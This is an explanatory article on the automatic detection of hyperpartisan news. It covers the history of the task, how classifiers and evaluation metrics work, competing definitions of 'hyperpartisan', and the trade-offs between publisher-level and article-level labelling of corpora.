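# Detecting hyperpartisan news automatically: definitions, labelled corpora, testing and the cost of errors

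## What the task is and how success is measured

Hyperpartisan news detection is a natural language processing task in which a program classifies a news article as hyperpartisan or not from its text. A hyperpartisan article takes the form of news but is extremely one-sided, ignoring opposing views or attacking them. *SemEval-2019 Task 4* (Kiesel, Mestre and colleagues, 2019) describes the task in nearly these terms, but *A systematic review of automated hyperpartisan news detection* (Maggini, Bassi and colleagues, 2025) found no definition shared by the 81 papers it reviewed.

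An invented example shows the difference. Here is a local story told plainly:

> The city council voted 6 to 3 on Tuesday to raise the bus fare from $2.00 to $2.50. Members who backed the increase said it would keep two night routes running. Members who opposed it said low-paid workers would bear most of the cost.

And here is the same vote in hyperpartisan form:

> Six council members showed on Tuesday exactly what they think of working people. In a shameless cash grab they jacked the bus fare up to $2.50, and the three colleagues with a conscience could not stop them. Remember this the next time these frauds come asking for your vote.

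Both versions give the day, the vote and the new fare correctly. The second leaves out the night routes, which were the whole case for the increase, and adds insults. It also gives no hint of which side wrote it. It could run on a left-wing site attacking a conservative council or on a right-wing site attacking a liberal one. Kiesel and colleagues deliberately ignored the distinction between left and right because earlier work had found that the two sides' hyperpartisan articles resemble each other in style more than either resembles mainstream news. Hyperpartisanship therefore differs from political slant, which is any lean to the left or right. A newspaper can lean mildly one way, report its opponents' arguments fairly, and never publish a hyperpartisan article.

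### Where the task came from

The word "hyperpartisan" caught on during the 2016 US presidential election. That year, the journalist John Herrman's *Inside Facebook's (Totally Insane, Unintentionally Gigantic, Hyperpartisan) Political-Media Machine* described a new kind of publisher: political pages made only for Facebook and built to do well in its news feed. Some people who run such pages consider the word an insult.

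BuzzFeed News put numbers on the phenomenon in October 2016. Its journalists had checked every post from nine Facebook pages over seven weekdays in September, 2,282 posts in all. Three of the pages were hyperpartisan and right-wing, three were hyperpartisan and left-wing, and three belonged to mainstream outlets. On the right-wing pages 38% of posts were mostly false or a mixture of true and false, and on the left-wing pages 19% were. These pages also had an enormous reach. The median post from Occupy Democrats, on the left, drew 10,931 shares, while the median post from CNN Politics drew 50, the best figure among the mainstream pages. (The comparison flatters the partisan pages somewhat, since mainstream pages post more often and rely on links, which spread less well than video.)

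In August 2017, BuzzFeed News published a much longer list with *Inside the Partisan Fight for Your News Feed*. It contained 667 partisan websites, 490 of them conservative and 177 liberal. At least 187 had launched in 2016. Money explained much of the growth, and at least five people or companies ran liberal and conservative sites at the same time. The list included well-known outlets such as Fox News and Mother Jones, and the reporters warned that it ranged from prize-worthy journalism to outright fabrication. It also recorded a set of sites that was changing quickly. Sastry (2018) and three co-authors, who studied a similar list of 668 sites, found a pattern of new sites appearing before the election and going silent after it.

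This journalism gave computer scientists examples that were already sorted, which they could not easily have produced themselves. In *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*, Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2017) recovered 1,627 of the articles behind the posts that BuzzFeed's journalists had checked, 826 from mainstream outlets and 801 from hyperpartisan ones. They built the first hyperpartisan news classifier, using only features of writing style such as short sequences of letters and word types, readability scores and the share of words inside quotation marks. In 2018, Emmanuel Vincent and Maria Mestre began gathering judgments of individual articles from people who had read them.

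Both efforts contributed to the 2019 shared task, which established hyperpartisan news detection as a field. Parra Escartín, Reijers and colleagues (2017), in *Ethical Considerations in NLP Shared Tasks*, define shared tasks as competitions in which research teams submit systems that address the same predefined challenge. The organisers hand out labelled data for training. The teams' systems then process a test set whose answers only the organisers hold, and the organisers score the output and publish a ranking. Because all the systems are tested on the same data, their scores are comparable, which is seldom true of scores from separate papers. The hyperpartisan task ran at SemEval, a long-standing series of workshops built around such competitions, and its organisers included academics and three people from the company Factmata.

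Forty-two teams completed the shared task, many more than usual. Nissim, Abzianidze and colleagues (2017) surveyed about 100 recent shared tasks in *Sharing Is Caring* and found an average of at most a dozen teams. The winning program matched the labels on 82% of the test articles, half of which were hyperpartisan.

### Who would use a classifier, and why it is not a fact-checker

A social media platform handles far more articles than its staff can read, and a false or inflammatory story does most of its damage in the first hours. Potthast and colleagues listed what a platform might do after detecting a fake news story: show a warning, hold the story back until the people concerned can respond, remove it, push the sender's account down the feed, cut off the account's advertising revenue, or ban the account. A platform could take the same measures against hyperpartisan articles, but the case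 for the harsher ones is weaker because one-sidedness is less serious than fabrication. Kiesel and colleagues suggested a gentler measure, a notice that encourages or discourages readers. They also foresaw filtering, and asked that it be handled carefully to avoid "unwarranted censorship".

Advertisers that don't want their brands next to political invective might want to avoid hyperpartisan pages, whether or not the stories are true. This would go further than the bans on fake news websites that BuzzFeed News reported in November 2016, when it said that Google was going to bar such sites from its advertising programme and that Facebook had soon done the same. A news app could use a hyperpartisanship score in the way Maggini and colleagues describe, where a system rates articles for bias and then suggests coverage of the same topic from other sources.

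None of these uses requires the program to determine whether an article is true. In fact-checking, a person or program takes each claim in turn, finds evidence and compares the two, which takes time and fails when no evidence is available yet. A style-based classifier analyzes how the article is written, so it can run as soon as the article appears.

Classifying articles as hyperpartisan also gives different results from classifying them as false. In the corpus that Potthast and colleagues built, 458 of the 801 articles from hyperpartisan outlets were rated mostly true, so a platform that treated "hyperpartisan" as "false" would have been wrong about more than half of them. The researchers also could not use style to tell which articles were true. Their classifier for finding false and half-false articles among the hyperpartisan ones reached a best F1 (a combined score, explained below, on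 which 1 is perfect) of 0.46, while calling every article false would have scored 0.56.

Still, about 97% of the false or half-false articles in the corpus came from hyperpartisan outlets, so Potthast and colleagues proposed using their classifier as a pre-filter to narrow down what fact-checkers look at first. That seems a sensible, modest use. But the 97% comes from nine outlets in a single week before an election, and the journalists had picked six of them because they were hyperpartisan.

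### From labelled examples to a flag

Most classifiers in this field learn from examples. Researchers collect articles, label each as hyperpartisan or not, and use an algorithm to find what distinguishes the two groups. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate naive Bayes, one of the oldest methods, with a film-review example small enough to work through by hand.

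The training data are five short reviews, three negative and two positive. The new review to classify is "predictable with no fun". The method treats a text as a bag of words, ignoring their order. It counts how often each word occurs in each group, adds one to every count so that a word missing from a group does not make that group's probability zero, and turns the counts into probabilities. "Predictable" occurs once among the 14 words of the negative reviews and never among the 9 words of the positive ones. With a vocabulary of 20 different words, its probability is (1 + 1) / (14 + 20), or 2/34, in a negative review and (0 + 1) / (9 + 20), or 1/29, in a positive one. "No" has the same probabilities. "Fun" is more likely in a positive review (2/29) than in a negative one (1/34). The program ignores "with" because it never occurred in training. For each group, the program multiplies the three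 word probabilities by the group's share of the training reviews, 3/5 for negative and 2/5 for positive. The result is about 0.00006 for negative and 0.00003 for positive. When these figures are scaled to add up to one, the review has a probability of roughly 65% of being negative.

A hyperpartisan news classifier works the same way, but its labels are "hyperpartisan" and "not hyperpartisan" instead of "negative" and "positive", and it is trained on several hundred or several thousand articles instead of five reviews. Newer methods replace the word counts with much richer representations of the text, but they still output a score between 0 and 1. The arithmetic does not depend on what the words mean, so if an outlet's name occurs only in articles labelled hyperpartisan, it counts as evidence of hyperpartisanship, just as "shameless" does.

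Someone must then choose the score above which the program flags an article. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page from a machine-learning course, gives the example of two emails that a spam filter scores at 0.51 and 0.99. With a threshold of 0.5 both go to the spam folder, and with a threshold of 0.95 only the second does. The obvious threshold, 0.5, is a poor choice when one kind of mistake is worse than the other or when the thing sought is rare, and both can easily be true of news.

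Large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, can now score a text from written instructions alone, without first learning from labelled examples. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) gave five such models the same instructions and compared their scores for 250 television news segments with the average scores of human coders. The best models accounted for 82 to 84% of the variation in the human scores, and the two with openly available weights for about 75%. These scores measure degrees of partisanship in broadcasts, not yes-or-no decisions about articles. Turning a prompted model's score into a flag still requires a threshold, as it does for any other model's score.

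Labels, flags and tags are different things. A label is the category an article has in a corpus, assigned by people or based on a list of outlets, and researchers treat it as the right answer. A flag is a classifier's decision that an article is hyperpartisan. A tag is a notice about slant or reliability that readers see beside an article or outlet. The bus-fare story may be labelled hyperpartisan even if a classifier doesn't flag it. A platform may flag the story without showing a tag, because it uses flags only to decide what its staff should read. Labels can also be wrong, and then a classifier's correct decision counts as an error.

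### Counting right and wrong flags

Suppose a classifier checks 100 articles, 20 of which are labelled hyperpartisan, and flags 25 of the 100. Comparing the flags with the labels gives four kinds of outcome, and the table that shows them is usually called a confusion matrix.

| | Labelled hyperpartisan | Labelled not hyperpartisan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 true positives | 10 false positives | 25 |
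| Not flagged | 5 false negatives | 70 true negatives | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

"Positive" here means only that the program flagged the article. A false positive is an ordinary article with a flag on it, and a false negative is a hyperpartisan article that slipped through. The standard measures are different ways of dividing up these four numbers:

- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that agree with the labels: (15 + 70) / 100, or 85%.
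- Precision is the share of flagged articles that really are hyperpartisan: 15 / 25, or 60%.
- Recall is the share of hyperpartisan articles that the classifier flags: 15 / 20, or 75%.
- The false positive rate is the share of non-hyperpartisan articles that the classifier wrongly flags: 10 / 80, or 12.5%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or 0.67.

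The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values. A program that flagged all 100 articles would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 20%. The ordinary average of these is 60%, but the F1 is only 0.33.

Accuracy is the easiest measure to understand, but also the most likely to mislead. A program that never flagged anything would classify 80 of these 100 articles correctly while missing every hyperpartisan one. Kiesel and colleagues could rank their 42 teams by accuracy because half of their test articles were hyperpartisan, so a program that flagged nothing would score only 50%. Few real news streams are likely to be split so evenly, and the same classifier's precision falls as hyperpartisan articles become rarer.

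People often confuse precision with the false positive rate because the same ten mistakes count towards both. Someone who reads the flagged articles will find that 40% of the flags are wrong, so precision is 60%. The false positive rate is the one-in-eight chance that an article from an ordinary newspaper will be flagged.

If the threshold is raised so that the classifier flags only 12 articles, 10 of them correctly, precision rises from 60% to 83% and the false positive rate drops from 12.5% to 2.5%, while recall falls from 75% to 50%. Accuracy rises to 88%, but F1 falls to 0.63. Whether this is an improvement depends on how serious each kind of error is, which the table doesn't show. Users can build that judgment into F-beta, the general form of F1 given in the lecture notes *Text Classification* (2026), where a beta below 1 puts more weight on precision. With beta at 0.5, the higher threshold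 scores 0.74 and the lower one 0.63.

F1 also leaves out the 70 true negatives, which matters a good deal to the outlets being screened. Potthast and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.78 and a recall of 0.89 for their first classifier, and called the result encouraging. The same table shows that the classifier correctly passed only 62% of the mainstream articles, which came from ABC News, CNN and Politico, and flagged the rest.

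## Writing a definition that annotators can apply

Annotators need a written definition of "hyperpartisan", and the choice of definition changes the labels. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026), Wessel, Spinde and colleagues asked 354 people in the United States to rate news articles for four types of bias on a scale from 1 to 6. They wrote three definitions of each type and showed each participant only one. The definitions of "linguistic bias" were loaded word choice, grammar that shifts responsibility for an action, and demeaning labels for people. Under these definitions, the average ratings for the same pool of 300 articles were 3.77, 3.40 and 2.97. Longer versions of the definitions, with more explanation and examples, made little difference. For three of the four types, ratings changed most for articles near the middle of the scale, which a definition is supposed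 to help annotators decide.

Hyperpartisanship was not one of the four types. Political bias, the closest to it, changed least, with its average shifting by at most 0.19 points between definitions. That is encouraging, but it may not hold for hyperpartisan news, whose rival definitions differ more than the three used for political bias (slant, coverage and framing). Wording matters even more when a language model does the labelling. When Wessel and colleagues gave four models the same task, switching definitions changed the models' average ratings of political bias by 0.37 to 0.76 points.

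### What the main definitions require

In their two-part definition for the 2019 shared task, Kiesel and colleagues wrote that hyperpartisan articles "mimic the form of regular news articles" and that opposing views are "either ignored or fiercely attacked". A calm article that never mentions the other side therefore qualifies, as does a furious one that mentions it only to insult it. The definition doesn't require falsehood, strong emotion or support for a party.

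The same paper's abstract defines hyperpartisan news differently, as news that takes an "extreme left-wing or right-wing standpoint". This definition concerns the position an article holds, not how it treats opponents. *Team QCRI-MIT at SemEval-2019 Task 4* (Saleh, Baly and colleagues, 2019), which describes the team's entry to the competition, quotes a third definition: "blind, prejudiced, or unreasoning allegiance" to a party, faction, cause or person. An annotator can only guess whether a writer's allegiance is blind. The definitions can also give opposite answers. An article that argues for abolishing private property and answers the objections fairly takes an extreme standpoint without ignoring or attacking anyone. An article that defends a centrist mayor by calling every critic a crook attacks opponents without taking an extreme standpoint.

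Potthast and colleagues use "hyperpartisan", in brackets, as a synonym for "extremely one-sided". Researchers often credit them with a broader definition, in which hyperpartisan news is also inflammatory, emotional and "often riddled with untruths", but in the original sentence that full list describes the viral stories that people were calling fake news. The list may describe typical examples of hyperpartisan news well, but it makes a poor test, because the sentence's qualifiers "typically" and "often" don't tell an annotator how to label an article that is one-sided, accurate and unemotional.

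Communication scholars define hyperpartisan news by the kind of publisher that produces it. *A Third Wave of Selective Exposure Research?* (Barnidge and Peacock, 2019) describes it as news that has an obviously one-sided agenda, pushes "anti-system messages" against mainstream media and establishment politics, and relies heavily on social media to spread. The anti-system messages separate it from older partisan news, such as partisan cable channels. De León's (2025) encyclopedia entry, *Hyperpartisan news*, likewise describes platforms that put advocacy before objectivity and often frame social issues as battles between "the people" and entrenched elites.

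These definitions suit research on outlets and audiences, but they are hard to apply to a single article. An annotator who sees only the text can't know how it spread. The anti-system requirement also excludes a newspaper that prints only praise for the government and abuse of its opponents. *Drifting Away from the Mainstream*, a study of news websites in six countries, avoids that problem by defining hyperpartisan news as a departure from journalistic norms such as impartiality, rather than from mainstream politics. But its coders still judged whole sites, looking for "a narrow and skewed political agenda" and no effort at balance.

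Lyu, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Assessment of Hyperpartisanship in News Titles*, broadened the term in another way. They count a headline as hyperpartisan if it expresses a one-sided opinion about a policy, party or politician in a biased and aggressive tone, or if it describes a conflict between opposing parties that indicates a polarized climate. They included conflict because reading about it, like reading one-sided opinion, may make the public seem more polarized. Coverage of conflict is reasonable to study, but it is different from hyperpartisanship. A headline such as "Parties clash over budget" can be fair to both parties, and a classifier trained to find such headlines would flag much ordinary political reporting.

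### Testing a definition based on exaggeration

Maggini and colleagues found no agreed definition of hyperpartisan news in computer science, partly because researchers had borrowed definitions of other things. At least four of the nine definitions quoted in their review mainly define media bias, disinformation or fake news. Some papers gave no definition at all.

The review proposes its own. Hyperpartisan articles show extreme one-sidedness, and they exaggerate at least one type of bias to promote an ideological perspective. The list of types includes spin, personal attacks, opinion presented as news, framing and selective coverage. Taking a stance is not enough, since what counts is how far the article exaggerates it. Maggini and colleagues illustrate this with pairs of sentences, three of which appear here in shortened form:

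| Type of bias | Biased | Hyperpartisan |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion statement | "It's clear that this is the best approach for our society." | "... anyone who disagrees is simply blind to the truth." |
| Ideology | "Socialist policies always lead to inefficiency and economic downfall." | "... destroys economies and personal freedoms every time it's implemented." |
| Political | "This party's proposal will bankrupt the nation." | "... a surefire way to plunge our country into insurmountable debt and chaos." |

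The opinion pair shows that hyperpartisanship is more than a matter of degree. Its second sentence adds an attack on everyone who disagrees, which is a difference in kind and the feature that Kiesel and colleagues look for. The other two pairs differ only in degree, and the difference is tiny. "Always" is already as absolute as "every time", and a bankrupt nation is not obviously a milder prospect than debt and chaos. Annotators could agree that the right-hand sentences are more heated and still have no idea how heated a new article must be to count as hyperpartisan.

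Omission is a bigger problem. In the proposed definition, "amplified linguistic elements" convey the ideological alignment, so the definition depends on strong language. Suppose a reporter took the hyperpartisan bus-fare story from the previous section, removed every insult, and still left out the night routes that were the reason for the increase. The article would be calm but just as one-sided. Kiesel and colleagues' definition covers it, because the article ignores the opposing case. The exaggeration test probably doesn't, even though selective coverage is on its list, because leaving out a fact adds no strong language to the article.

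The proposal is more useful as a checklist than as a definition, because it still depends on "extreme one-sidedness", the phrase that needs explaining. Annotators could use it to record which types of bias they found and how strong each was, so researchers could later see why two people disagreed.

### Neighbouring categories

**Fake news.** Hyperpartisan articles can be accurate. The journalists who checked the 2016 corpus could rate an article "mostly true" even if its writer interpreted events in their own way, so long as the writer did not misrepresent or invent anything. They gave that rating to 28 of the 30 articles from The Other 98%, a left-wing hyperpartisan outlet. The boundary with fake news is unclear because an article can mislead without containing a false sentence. For example, a reader of the calm bus-fare story would believe that the council had no reason for the increase.

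Mild slant differs from hyperpartisanship in degree, so whoever writes the definition has to decide where the cut-off falls. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (Spinde, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2023) describes "statement bias", in which journalists let their own opinions into a text, sometimes so faintly that the only sign is a little more criticism of one side. Most newspapers probably do this now and then, and a careless definition can label all of it hyperpartisan. One prompt in *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* (2025) has a language model check whether the article ignores, misrepresents or dismisses opposing arguments, which is a good thing to check. But the prompt then offers only two answers, "neutral", meaning balanced, factual and objective, and "hyperpartisan", meaning "Biased, one-sided, or manipulative". A slightly slanted article is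 biased, so a model that follows the wording will call it hyperpartisan.

A standard definition of propaganda, which Panievsky (2026) quotes in *Anti-Media Media*, is a "deliberate, systematic attempt to shape perceptions" and direct behaviour to suit the propagandist. This requires a purpose and usually a campaign, while a hyperpartisan article may come from a sincere believer or from someone who wants advertising revenue. Propaganda can also be mild in tone. Saleh and colleagues nevertheless treated propaganda and hyperpartisan news as closely related, relying on an older argument that all biased messages are propagandistic, whether or not anyone intended the bias. Without the requirement of intention, little separates the two categories. Annotators can't see intention anyway, so a definition for labelling articles works better if it leaves intention out and accepts some overlap.

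Opinion pieces are allowed to take sides, and the requirement that an article mimic news should exclude those openly presented as opinion, but it is not always easy to tell news from opinion online. Kiesel and colleagues' printed example of a non-hyperpartisan article is a chatty post from the environmental magazine Grist, which begins by calling a newspaper op-ed "a pleasant surprise". The post is plainly opinionated but not at all hyperpartisan. A link on social media may also omit the "Opinion" label shown on the newspaper's own site, so readers may disagree about whether the same text is news or comment.

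**Satire.** Satire also borrows the form of news and can attack one side harshly. Potthast and colleagues distinguish it by its purpose, which is to amuse with more or less obvious lies, and they insist that nobody should ever filter it. In a test on 360 articles, half of them satirical, their style-based classifier told satire from real news with 82% accuracy. An 18% error rate means quite a few mistakes for a category that is supposed to be exempt from filtering. Annotators also misjudge satire, especially when the joke depends on the name of the site and the corpus has removed it. It is safest to give satire its own label and let annotators see where the article appeared.

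### Five borderline cases

The following cases are invented, and each is the kind of article that annotators will meet sooner or later.

1. A daily newspaper runs a signed editorial under the heading "Opinion". It urges readers to oppose a school-funding bill, calls the bill's supporters vandals and never gives their reasons. The headline is "The vandals coming for our schools".
2. Reporters at the same newspaper use bank records to show that the governing party's treasurer took $40,000 from a road contractor. The article is accurate and includes the treasurer's denial. The headline is "Party treasurer took $40,000 from contractor, records show".
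3. A river charity's news site reports, correctly and calmly, that nitrate levels exceeded the legal limit at nine of 12 places downstream of dairy farms. It mentions the charity's demand for stricter limits but not the farmers' case against them. The headline gives only the test results.
4. A satirical site announces "Council votes to leave the poor at the bus stop forever", with made-up quotations from delighted council members.
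5. A news agency reports a rally at which a candidate called the other party's leaders traitors and said they should leave the country. It attributes every insult to the candidate and includes a reply. The headline is "Candidate calls rival party's leaders traitors".

The table applies four definitions to them: the shared task's two-part definition, the 2025 review's exaggeration test, the communication scholars' three-part definition, and the rule for headlines.

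| Case | News form, opposing views ignored or attacked | Exaggerated bias | One-sided, anti-system, spread on social media | Headline: aggressive opinion or partisan conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed editorial | No | Yes, if it counts as a news article | No | Yes |
| Damaging investigation | No | No | No | No |
| Charity's factual report | Yes | No | No | No |
| Satire | Yes, read literally | Yes, read literally | Probably not | Probably |
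| Report of an extreme speech | No | No | No | Yes |

Only the investigation gets the same verdict under every rule, and a different headline would have changed that. If the newspaper had chosen "Opposition demands treasurer's resignation", the same article would have been labelled hyperpartisan under the headline rule. An annotator who went by the amount of criticism would also get it wrong, since nearly all the criticism falls on one party because its treasurer took the money.

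The charity's report is the hardest case for the shared task's definition. It ignores an opposing view, but so mildly that few people would call it extreme. Panievsky argues that openly ideological outlets can report facts properly and still do what a democracy needs from its media. Her example is the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, which is openly liberal but follows professional practices such as fact-checking in its news reporting. Calling the charity's report hyperpartisan because of who published it would contradict her argument. A sensible fix is to require that the missing view be central to the story. The night routes were the whole reason for the vote in the bus-fare article, whereas the farmers' opinion of stricter limits has no bearing on the nitrate readings. If the charity's report had been mainly about the demand for new limits, leaving out the farmers would matter much more.

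The rally report shows that annotators should also judge the article's own voice separately from the people it quotes, a rule that none of the four definitions states. The report quotes the word "traitors", so the exaggeration test gives "no" only if annotators make this distinction. A reporter can still build a hyperpartisan article entirely from quotations by choosing them all from one side.

### Why most definitions leave out left and right

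Kiesel and colleagues disregarded the distinction between left and right because the two sides are similar in style. Another good reason to disregard it is that the same publisher can produce content for both sides. Barnidge and Peacock describe a publisher, Cyrus Massoumi, who ran a conservative page called Truth Monitor and a liberal one called Truth Examiner. He called his content "always inflammatory", so separate definitions for the two pages would have described the same product.

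Left and right are also hard to apply across countries. Panievsky notes that the free Israeli newspaper Israel Today backed Benjamin Netanyahu but often covered his right-wing rivals negatively. An annotator looking for a right-wing standpoint would misunderstand such coverage, because the newspaper was loyal to Netanyahu himself. Some of the studies that Maggini and colleagues reviewed placed articles on five- or seven-point scales from far left to far right. These scales measure political position, so a vicious article defending a centrist would be rated in the middle, alongside the plainest news reports.

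Annotators may treat left and right unequally even when the definition mentions neither. Lyu and colleagues found that right-leaning outlets used a higher proportion of hyperpartisan headlines than left-leaning or centrist ones. A result like that could reflect how the outlets write, how the annotators judged them or which outlets were chosen, and researchers can investigate the cause only if they have recorded political slant. Slant is best recorded as a separate label that plays no part in deciding whether an article is hyperpartisan.

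### Which positions deserve a hearing

All definitions built on one-sidedness face a more basic objection. To say that an article ignores opposing views, an annotator has to decide which views it should have included, and that is itself a political judgment. Few people would call an article about the Moon landings hyperpartisan for leaving out people who think they were faked, but many would say it of an article on abortion law that quoted only one side. Annotators' own politics are likely to matter in less clear cases, such as whether a report on climate policy must include someone who doubts that the climate is warming.

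Annotators who appeal to journalistic norms can still disagree about how to apply them. *Drifting Away from the Mainstream* lists both reliance on evidence and impartiality among the norms that hyperpartisan sites abandon, but the two can conflict when the evidence strongly favours one side. Panievsky's criteria require competing views to be evidence-based, which resolves the Moon landings example but helps less with disputes about values. The council members in the bus-fare story could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether low-paid workers should pay for night buses.

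There is also evidence that the bias people see depends on their own views. Spinde and colleagues describe the hostile media phenomenon, in which opposing groups each rate the same article as biased against them. Wessel and colleagues found that participants' political orientation had almost no effect on their ratings, but they reported this effect across all articles, which came from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. This result may still be consistent with the hostile media phenomenon, because the effects could cancel out if liberals were harsher on conservative articles and conservatives were equally harsh on liberal ones.

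The objection limits what a definition should ask for, but it doesn't make the category useless. Annotators can apply a narrow rule fairly consistently: an article should give the main reasons of the people it attacks and of those who took the other side in the decision it reports. Under this rule, the Moon-landing article passes and both one-sided versions of the bus-fare story fail. The rule is itself biased, because it favours people who have a seat on the council or a spokesperson reporters can call, and a group that nobody consulted may not count as a side. Annotators should therefore also write down which view they think is missing or unfairly attacked. When two annotators disagree, researchers can then see whether they read the article differently or have different ideas about whose views it should have included.

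## Labelling articles and choosing a corpus

Researchers can label articles in two ways. They can pay people to read and judge each article, which produces by-article labels. Or they can use an existing list of outlet ratings and give every article its outlet's rating, which produces by-publisher labels. Machine-learning researchers call the second method distant supervision because the label comes from information about the article's source, without anyone having to read the article.

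### Rating the outlet or the article

By-publisher labels are very cheap. Kiesel and colleagues used ratings of 383 outlets to label 754,000 articles for the 2019 shared task, almost 2,000 articles per rating. Few research groups could afford by-article labels on that scale. For *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment* (2020), Bhuiyan, Zhang and colleagues paid each crowd rater $150 to judge the credibility of 50 articles, or $3 per judgment. At that price, three judgments on each of 754,000 articles would cost about $6.8 million.

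An invented example shows the problem with labelling articles by publisher. A hyperpartisan site publishes 100 articles, of which 60 are hyperpartisan and 40 are plain reports. A mainstream newspaper also publishes 100, of which three are hyperpartisan. By-publisher labels are wrong for 43 of these 200 articles, or 21.5%. The errors fall on every plain report from the partisan site and every hyperpartisan piece in the newspaper, so they may do more harm than random errors would. These articles are the most useful for training a program to distinguish how an article is written from where it appeared. A program that merely recognised the two publishers would agree with all 200 labels, while one that detected hyperpartisanship perfectly would agree with only 157. Kiesel and colleagues gave this explanation for why most of the best teams in their competition found little use for the by-publisher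 articles.

The best measurement of how well outlet labels match article labels comes from *DpgMedia2019* (Yeh, Loni and colleagues, 2019), which labelled articles from 11 DPG Media newspapers in the Netherlands both ways. For the outlet labels, subscribers placed themselves on a scale from extreme left (−2) to extreme right (2), and the researchers treated the three newspapers with average scores furthest from zero as partisan. For the article labels, subscribers judged pieces from the previous day's paper. The paper's percentages work out to 115 partisan articles among 427 from the "partisan" newspapers (27%) and 86 among 339 from the others (25%). The outlet's label therefore matched the readers' label for 368 of 766 articles (48%), slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

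That is close to a worst case for outlet ratings. No newspaper's average was further than 0.64 from zero, all of the newspapers have professional editors who review articles, and the politics of a newspaper's subscribers is only a rough guide to its reporting. The readers also agreed very little with each other, so some of the mismatch comes from their labels. Outlet ratings would surely work better for distinguishing Occupy Democrats from CNN.

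Labelling articles by publisher still produces serious errors on American news. In the by-publisher corpus, every article from the conservative site PJ Media counts as hyperpartisan, but Lazaridou, Löser and colleagues (2020) found in *Discovering Biased News Articles Leveraging Multiple Human Annotations* that crowd workers who read individual PJ Media articles did not judge all of them biased. They also trained the same simple classifier on different labels and tested it on the same balanced set of articles. Its precision was 0.54 with 750,000 by-publisher labels, barely better than flagging every article, and 0.90 with 759 labels from journalists.

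### How Vincent and Mestre filtered a crowd

The by-article labels for the shared task grew out of a pilot study at the company Factmata, which Vincent and Mestre (2018) describe in *Crowdsourced Measure of News Articles Bias*. They started with about 1,000 articles on which one of Factmata's customers had been running advertisements. These were heavily read pages from mainstream outlets and from partisan, blog-like sites. Fifty people on the crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower, later renamed Figure Eight, opened the web pages and answered the question "Overall, how biased is this article?" Between five and 15 people rated each article on this scale:

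| Rating | Name | When to give it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unbiased | Trivial topics, or neutral and factual writing about politics |
| 2 | Fairly unbiased | Contentious topics, treated fairly neutrally |
| 3 | Somewhat biased | Some bias, bias that is impossible to determine, or bias both for and against the same target |
| 4 | Biased | Overtly favours or denigrates a side, typically an opinion piece with little fairness |
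| 5 | Extremely biased | Emphatic support or belittling, disregard for accuracy, an attempt to stir up emotion or action |

The instructions also included sample passages. Two were hyperpartisan, one against Donald Trump and one against Hillary Clinton, and the one against Clinton ended by urging readers to share it on Facebook. A passage praising Trump for stock market records was a 4. A friendly description of a pharmacy's money orders was a 1, to show that being positive about something isn't bias. Contributors were to set aside their own politics and ignore the website's name and look.

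These instructions differ from the definition that Kiesel and colleagues later published. They include accuracy, which the shared task's definition leaves out. They use opinion pieces as the typical example of a 4, although hyperpartisan articles are supposed to take the form of news. The middle rating covers both mild bias and not knowing, so nobody can tell which a contributor meant.

To find out whose ratings to trust, Vincent and Mestre had two experts, a journalist and a fact-checker, review a quarter of the articles. Each expert listed the ratings they would accept for each article, and the researchers merged the two lists, which usually left two acceptable ratings, such as 4 and 5. If one expert accepted only ratings above 3 and the other only ratings below 3, the researchers left the article out of the resulting "gold" set.

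Each contributor then received a reliability score, R = a / (a + b), where *a* is the number of acceptable answers on gold articles and *b* is a weighted count of the unacceptable ones. An answer one point away from the nearest acceptable rating adds 1 to *b*, two points away adds 2, three points adds 5, and four points adds 10.

For example, a contributor might rate ten gold articles and give eight acceptable answers, one that is off by one point, and one that is off by three. Then *a* is 8, *b* is 1 + 5 = 6, and R is 8/14, or 0.57, although 80% of the answers were acceptable. If both mistakes had been off by one point, R would have been 8/10, or 0.80. Because of the weights, large misses lower R much more than small ones. A contributor with one three-point miss and no other mistakes needs 12 acceptable answers to get above 0.7, and a contributor with one four-point miss needs 24.

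R doesn't show how many answers it is based on, since three acceptable answers out of three and 60 out of 60 both give a score of 1. Vincent and Mestre therefore treated R as the average of a beta distribution, a curve over the possible values of a contributor's true reliability. The curve is wide for someone who has rated few gold articles and narrows as they rate more.

Filtering contributors by R greatly increased agreement. Vincent and Mestre measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. It was 0.078 for all contributors, barely above chance, but 0.40 for those with R above 0.5 and 0.76 for those with R above 0.7.

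Reliability also determined how much each rating counted towards an article's final score. In the stricter of two schemes, a rating's weight was 10 to the power of 4 × (R − 0.5), so a perfect contributor counted 100 times as much as one with an R of 0.5, and about 50 times as much as the contributor in the example above. An article headed "The invasion of Canada", about "hordes of illegal aliens", had a plain average of 3.0, which would have put it in the undecided middle, but the strict weights raised its average to 4.11.

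Even the reliable contributors disagreed about roughly a third of the articles. Vincent and Mestre kept these as a third category and trained their model to recognise articles it could not classify. That seems more useful than discarding the disputed articles.

### Truth, or agreement with two people

Keeping only contributors who agreed with the experts would have raised alpha whoever the experts were, because people who each agree with a third person usually agree with one another. If the journalist and the fact-checker had both considered every attack on the government biased, the filter would have kept contributors who thought the same, and alpha would still have risen. The alpha of 0.76 is therefore not proof that the remaining contributors were identifying real bias.

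The filter probably rejects contributors more for carelessness than for dissent. The experts typically accepted two ratings, and the gold set left out articles on which they took opposite sides. The heaviest penalties are for calling the money-order text extremely biased or the Clinton passage unbiased, and few political outlooks would lead anyone to do either. Lazaridou and colleagues later trained a classifier on the unfiltered ratings, and it did about as well as random guessing. If the rejected contributors had held a consistent rival view of bias, the classifier should have learned at least some of it.

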